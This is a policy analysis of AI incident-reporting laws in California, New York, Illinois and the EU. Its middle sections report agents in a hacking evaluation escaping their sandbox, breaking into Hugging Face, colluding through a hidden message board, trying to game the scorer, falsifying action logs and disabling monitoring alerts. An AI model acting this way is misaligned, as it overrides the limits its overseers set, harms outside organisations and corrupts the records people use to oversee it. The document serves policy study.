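Bommasani and colleagues, like Kolt and colleagues before them, want disclosure to provide evidence for later rules. They cite the tobacco industry as a warning, because it knew for years that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. SB 53 follows their report's advice to require incident reports from developers and accept voluntary ones from users, who notice problems that developers miss.

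Supporters also argued that the law would cost very little. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", in a letter quoted in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Small companies would bear no burden. Wiener presented the bill as a way to show that "safety does not stifle success". The state's justice department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for an earlier version, in which the attorney general would have received the reports.

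Even if the large developers already did most of what the law requires, the main change is that their promises are now binding. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which a company could previously publish and then quietly ignore when a competitor released a better model. The law also makes disclosure compulsory for companies that had published little. The legislature found that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information.

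As a side effect, this approach gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise and demanding promises, which carry more legal risk than vague ones. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, since journalists and rival companies can see when one becomes weaker.

Starting with disclosure also took time. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced the state's AI policy by roughly two years. Wiener now considers its defeat a mistake. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

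### The critics' objections and the text

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal law because it has no verification, no minimum standard, no flexible way to update its rules and no emergency response. The group also argues that the law does not require a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce that risk. Some of these objections fit the law's text better than others.

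The group is right about verification. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, and a release report must disclose how far they were involved, but a company that used none could comply by saying so. SB 53 makes companies keep unredacted versions of their safety records but gives no official an express right to see them, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request them. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification, so the legislature left out part of the advice on which it based the law.

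The objection about standards is slightly overstated. ARI claims that a company could in effect publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a statement that the company does none of this would arguably not qualify. But a weak protocol would, since the bill sets no particular standard, as the committee's analysis confirms. A company can also drop a commitment it finds inconvenient. The 30-day period for publishing changes even seems to allow a company to weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the new framework weeks later.

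ARI acknowledges that its complaint about updating applies mainly to Congress. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend the law fairly easily. The Department of Technology must recommend new definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it can propose criteria other than training compute. But the definitions do not change until legislators act, and in the meantime efficiency gains allow increasingly capable models to be trained with less compute than the threshold.

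The act creates no emergency power over models. The 24-hour rule gets information to the police or another authority quickly, but any power to respond must come from another law. The act provides for court orders only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

The statute does not directly require a company to reduce a risk it has found. But if the company's framework commits it to adding safeguards above a certain level of danger, releasing a model above that level without them breaks the law. Under this arrangement, which supporters praise, the public gets as much protection as each company chooses to offer.

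*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 critique from Stanford Law School, is harsher. It gives the law an average of 1.75 out of 5 on four principles: governance, safety, accountability and data stewardship. It argues that SB 53 requires companies to describe their precautions when it should require them to prove that the precautions work. In its view, such a law "would not have prevented Chernobyl", but would have made the reactor look regulated. It also notes that disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 financial crash and that nutritional labels have not ended obesity.

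The critique is right to distinguish between describing a precaution and proving that it works, and this distinction is central to the law's weakness. Its scores are less convincing. It does not mention that companies must comply with their own frameworks, which is the law's most important enforceable duty. It also gives data stewardship the lowest mark, 1 out of 5, partly because developers need not disclose where their training data came from, although another Californian law already requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. The examples of the crash and obesity show that disclosure is not enough to solve a large problem, but not how much worse things would have been without it.

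### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks of its taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, meaning it might enable serious cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards the framework required.

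The dispute described in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) is about how to read one passage of OpenAI's framework. The framework required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex's "high" cybersecurity rating was enough to trigger them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that it had not shown this ability. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said that it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

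OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, another sponsor of the bill, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

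SB 53's exception for good faith covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, an honest mistake would therefore still be a violation, although the court could take it into account in setting the penalty. A court might instead accept OpenAI's interpretation of the framework, which the company wrote and can change. Either way, someone outside OpenAI would have to judge whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the law provides no independent evaluator to do it.

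The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about disclosure. Within days of the release, a small watchdog group found a possible breach by comparing two published documents, which is how transparency is supposed to work. But the model was already on the market, and the watchdog could not itself sue the company.

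### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original RAISE Act required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to hold back models that posed unreasonable risks. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

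Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version of New York's act requires the same safety frameworks and release reports as California's law. This weakens one of ARI's arguments, because the group had used the original RAISE Act as a model for a minimum standard. CSIS considers the removal of the act's whistleblower protections a missed opportunity.

In other respects New York went further than California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent danger to life. Large developers must register with the state and renew every two years. The penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers, will oversee the law, and the department has broad powers to write rules and enforce them. This partly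 answers the objection about updating, because officials can fill in details without waiting for another statute. It also means the reports will go to a regulator used to examining companies that are reluctant to disclose information, although banking supervisors have no obvious expertise in biological weapons or deceptive models.

With New York's shorter deadline, officials will learn sooner about the few events that qualify. The deadline will not increase the number of incidents reported, because New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and reports still depend on a similar concept of a critical safety incident.

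### Illinois and the outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It passed the Senate with five votes against and the House with none (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois together account for about 40% of the American AI market, enough to make their rules a national standard in practice.

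Illinois's law mostly follows the other two, but it adds a yearly audit of every large frontier developer, starting in 2028. The signed version sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day deadline.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes how the audits will work. The auditor must employ or hire people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but cannot make payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor reports whether the developer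 has substantially complied with the law, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
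| Deadline if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told legislators that the audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Taken literally, this is wrong, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not need an audit. Kudon's broader worry was that the law would reach more companies over time. He argued that AI companies are growing fast enough for $500 million in revenue to become ordinary, and that a small company that adapts someone else's very large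 open model might count as a frontier developer.

The revenue point has some force, since the law fixes the figure in dollars. The worry about adapted models seems weaker. California's definition depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and Latham & Watkins consider Illinois's thresholds materially identical. A start-up that uses a little computing power to refine a giant model would therefore probably not qualify. Even if it did, it would have to hire an auditor only if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

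TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a supporter of the law who helped to shape the bill, pointed out that a model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world" even if an auditor confirmed that the company had done everything in its framework.

An auditor could have settled part of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by examining OpenAI's tests and internal documents, which the Midas Project could not see. The auditor would still have had to interpret the ambiguous passage, and could not have objected if the framework had clearly required no safeguards. The audit therefore largely answers ARI's objection about verification, but not the one about standards. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors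 rarely understand frontier models, and the researchers who do may lack auditing experience or independence from the companies.

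## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI safety evaluation, AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long task with little human direction.) The break-in was the first large test of the reporting laws. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and the state office that receives reports under it concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI admitted responsibility.

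### How a hacking test reached another company

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers whose only outside connection was an internal service for installing software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its products from hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that it never planned to release accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model of similar size, also took part.

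The agents found flaws in the installation service and used them to reach the internet. There they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

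The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

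The agents were trying to pass the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that within four hours the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained their answers. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in did not help them.

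Some agents joined the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had warnings more than six weeks before the break-in. The dates below come mainly from its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing both, around 26 May |
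| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the installation service | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, built a new message board and found Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on these tests |
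| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own part in it |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on the 16th; OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and, on the 20th, to connect them with Hugging Face |
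| 21 July | | OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that the break-in came from its own test.

Accounts differ on who discovered OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had found the activity internally. California later alleged that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The technical report partly supports both accounts. OpenAI's own alert exposed the agents on 19 July, but the company confirmed their link to the attack by comparing evidence with Hugging Face, which had already shut the intruder out.

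OpenAI attributes the missed warnings to a failure to pass information on. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The company says its current monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI used the incident to improve its monitoring methods. Still, it had the monitors before July and did not apply them to a test in which it had deliberately removed other safeguards.

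### The limits of an invited investigation

METR and Redwood had unusually good access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning. But there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so left out both the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR could say whether it thought anything important was missing. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly dealt with "OpenAI's organizational failures".

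METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It also depends on companies inviting it back, which is a subtler problem. To its credit, METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. That influence is a good reason to have some investigators who don't need a company's invitation.

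### Did California's law require a report?

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because it caused no injury or catastrophic harm and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason rules out the three kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 that require actual harm. The second reason is too broad, because SB 53 has no general exemption for evaluations. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind, a model's deception of its developer, and only when the evaluation is meant to provoke that deception. It does not cover ExploitGym, which tests hacking.

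OpenAI arguably did have to report the incident. The agents forged credentials to get past the company's controls. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. To be reportable, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about the dangers of highly capable agents.

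The argument has weaknesses. All the falsified entries that METR saw were small trials, and the agents' deception seldom seemed aimed at humans rather than the scorer. A court might also decide that breaking through a security control is different from deceiving the developer who built it. If OpenAI trained the models with less computing power than the law's threshold, none of the four categories applies.

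California's officials took the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR published its evidence of falsified records 16 days later. The office has also said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the statute, but "cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" is a strange way to classify this incident. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident differently, so OpenAI may still have owed a report in Europe.

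OpenAI spoke to American authorities without being compelled to. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear from this statement which authorities OpenAI told, when it told them, and whether they learned more than the public did.

### If the law had covered it

A broader definition alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because coverage was only the first of the five steps between an event and its prevention. Reporting deadlines run from discovery. The agents had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until 20 July. California's 15-day deadline would therefore have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had made the connection public. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, had that law been in force.

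A duty to report near misses might have helped more. If a 72-hour deadline had run from the alert on 27 June, officials would have received a report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. With a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

An early report would still have been limited by OpenAI's understanding of events. On 27 June its staff knew that agents were using the installation service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, and they decided that the test could continue. An official with the same facts might have agreed, but the official would have had no stake in finishing the test and might have asked whether agents had done this before. Another team at OpenAI had seen them do so in May.

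Outside specialists needed several visits to understand the event, even after it was over. California's emergency office would have needed people with similar skills, or the money to hire them, within days.

The office also could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, because SB 53 does not give it that power. Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July and all use of the internal model on 25 July. It has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might well have stopped the June test, but only if someone had first classified the alert as severe.

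### The incidents that came to light later

After the Hugging Face case became public, other developers found escapes of their own. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* notes that Anthropic reviewed its past evaluations and disclosed in July that Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. By late August, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

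Anthropic published a second set of cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The company described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

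The false tip did little damage, but in some ways it is more worrying for a reporting system than the break-in, because it was much harder to notice than seven hundred agents attacking a technology company. It looked like the nonsense that a public website receives every day, and neither the sender's developer nor the recipient had much reason to investigate it. The developer did not know what its model had done during those two months, so no reporting deadline, however short, would have started to run.

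California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while publicly disclosing only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua. These are cases that the company reported, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have found many of them only when it searched its records after July. But by the time it spoke to investigators, it knew about all of them, and roughly two-thirds were still not public. Better monitoring would not have made them public, but a duty to report might have, if it covered incidents that injure nobody.

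A later disclosure comes closer to SB 53's deception category. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this deceptively in ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the dispute would be about how much the behaviour increased the risk of a catastrophe.

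### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many news reports described the models as having gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected that this description confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function. In comments quoted by Common Dreams, she argued that OpenAI had directed the models to do the task and given them the access to do it, and that few people understand the limits of sandboxes. On this view, the break-in was an engineering failure in which a company instructed powerful hacking software to get a high score and ran it in a weak sandbox.

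The evidence supports much of Khlaaf's argument. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, so the protections the company had removed were effective. California's lawyers agree with Khlaaf on this point for their own reasons, since a predictable accident is easier to blame on a defendant than a machine rebellion.

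Inadequate containment only partly explains the break-in. OpenAI had directed the agents to attack particular test programs, but they attacked a real company, even after some had reasoned that doing so was outside their task. They also worked together in ways that OpenAI had tried to prevent. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Stronger sandboxes would have prevented this break-in but would not have removed the tendency behind it, which could matter wherever the agents need internet access to do their jobs.

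It is safer for a reporting law not to depend on whether an event is called a "loss of control", because a company that regards the event as a sandbox failure could decide in good faith that it need not report it. A duty to report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission would leave less room for dispute.

### From voluntary disclosure to a lawsuit

Attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI after the break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, lists their demands: preserve the records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the breach until the company can show that it is safe. The letter requested these steps and threatened litigation under consumer and privacy laws. The announcement also states that OpenAI had "released" the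 experimental model, but the model never left the company. The error matters because rules that apply at release would not have covered the model.

In August, OpenAI itself proposed strengthening SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal controls. The proposal deals with the second step of the chain, noticing the event, which SB 53 largely leaves to the company. It would have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. As worded, it probably would not cover the false police tip, which required no security breach and exposed no confidential information.

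In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the events companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Widening the definition is difficult. A federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's admission cites the Hugging Face attack, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill would require reports only of events outside structured testing.

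California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, almost four months after the company's admission. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems. It also argues that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares.

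The complaint's caption cites the statutes for those two claims but not SB 53. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, describes the same two claims. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can prove one by showing a breach of another statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its published safety framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53.

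The older laws cover conduct that SB 53 does not make reportable, but enforcement is slow and comes after the damage. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000. Other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and change its practices. A court order governing how the company tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

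Even the subpoena may not have produced a full account. Bonta's office says that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replies that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, has notified affected organisations, and will keep engaging constructively with the state. It also says that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

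### How much credit voluntary disclosure deserves

Opponents of heavier rules can make a good case from these events. OpenAI admitted responsibility one day after making the connection, much sooner than any of the state laws would have required for an incident without imminent danger to life. It published a long technical report with embarrassing details, including the decision in June to let the test continue, and gave outside researchers access that no American statute guarantees them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration. A company that expected prosecution for every admission might have consulted its lawyers before involving its engineers.

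The other reading is that the public was lucky that the victim was Hugging Face. The company had a capable security team and its own AI tools for investigating the attack, and it was willing to publish what it found. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server before the two companies shared their findings. OpenAI deserves credit for coming forward quickly, but silence would have been risky, since Hugging Face might soon have identified it anyway.

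The case is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if nobody else could find out. Mission Local reports that Reuters connected OpenAI with the hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May, which the company had not disclosed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute argued after the July admission that governments cannot rely on "hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information", and Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded in August that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants compulsory incident reports and a power to investigate. The power to investigate is essential because a company that misunderstands its own incident, as OpenAI did in June, can file an honest report that leaves out the danger.

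## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has both things Arnold wants. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 it has also let the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand information from those developers, test their models, order changes and take a model off the European market. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office in Brussels. It is less clear whether the duty to report covers the events that give early warning, and whether that small office will act against companies that are mostly American.

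### Five duties for the most capable models

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This definition is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk, and it sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

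A company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, must do five things:

1. Notify the Commission. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The company has two weeks to notify, counted from when the model crosses that line or the company learns that it will.
2. Test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including red-team tests.
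3. Assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
4. Protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against attackers.
5. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

The first duty is a form of registration. The company can argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk, but the Commission decides.

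The third duty goes further than anything in SB 53 because it requires the company to reduce the risks, not just follow its own safety framework. This would address one of ARI's complaints about the California law.

The EU's threshold is also a tenth of California's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model falls between the two. More efficient training will make the lower threshold less effective too, but the Commission, unlike California's Department of Technology, can change the number without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold.

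### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how good a test has to be or how many days count as "undue delay". Those details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. *Article 55 obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* allows companies to rely on such a code to show that they comply, until the EU publishes a formal standard.

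*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says they can also expect more requests for information.

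The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the kind of harm:

| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

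The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The reporting deadline is longer for a death than for a hacking attack, which makes sense because a government can do more about an attack that is still spreading. The five-day category also covers the theft of model weights even if no one has been hurt, which SB 53 does not.

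Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing the model. The Code calls for independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The company still writes the report, chooses the evaluators and decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

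The AI Office has three powers, which Christoph describes as steps of increasing severity.

The office can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, and the developer "shall supply the information requested" (European Commission, *Article 91*).

If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access, including to the source code if necessary. An evaluation can also follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts who advise the office. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the detailed procedure, which took effect on 10 August 2026 and gives a company the right to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it.

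The Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer promises its own remedy, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter.

All three powers are backed by a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation. Christoph gives a lower limit, of 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. A legal analysis on Mondaq applies the full 3% to those failures too, and the wording of Article 101, which sets the fines, supports that reading.

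The AI Act gives the EU a power to act that SB 53 lacks, but that power is limited in two ways. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern, which takes time. Its strongest measures also concern the European market. An order to withdraw a model would stop Europeans from buying it, but wouldn't stop the developer from running it on its own computers elsewhere. To prevent that, the Commission would have to rely on the threat of losing European customers.

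The office also prefers to talk with developers before taking enforcement action. In an explanation of what would change in August, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes". Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, suggests much the same. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect, and later against TikTok and Meta, but the early cases produced no fines in the first year.

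### The first requests for information

The office used the first of its powers, requesting information, within a month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is probably right about when the office sent them, since his firm deals with the recipients. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, made the requests public on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. The Commission confirmed them on 1 September.

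Virkkunen said in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 others received questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

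On 9 October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, along with several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Both American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Among other things, the office asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

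The AI Office could demand more information from every leading developer at once under the AI Act, without first showing that any of them had broken the law, whereas California's attorney general had to rely on general consumer law.

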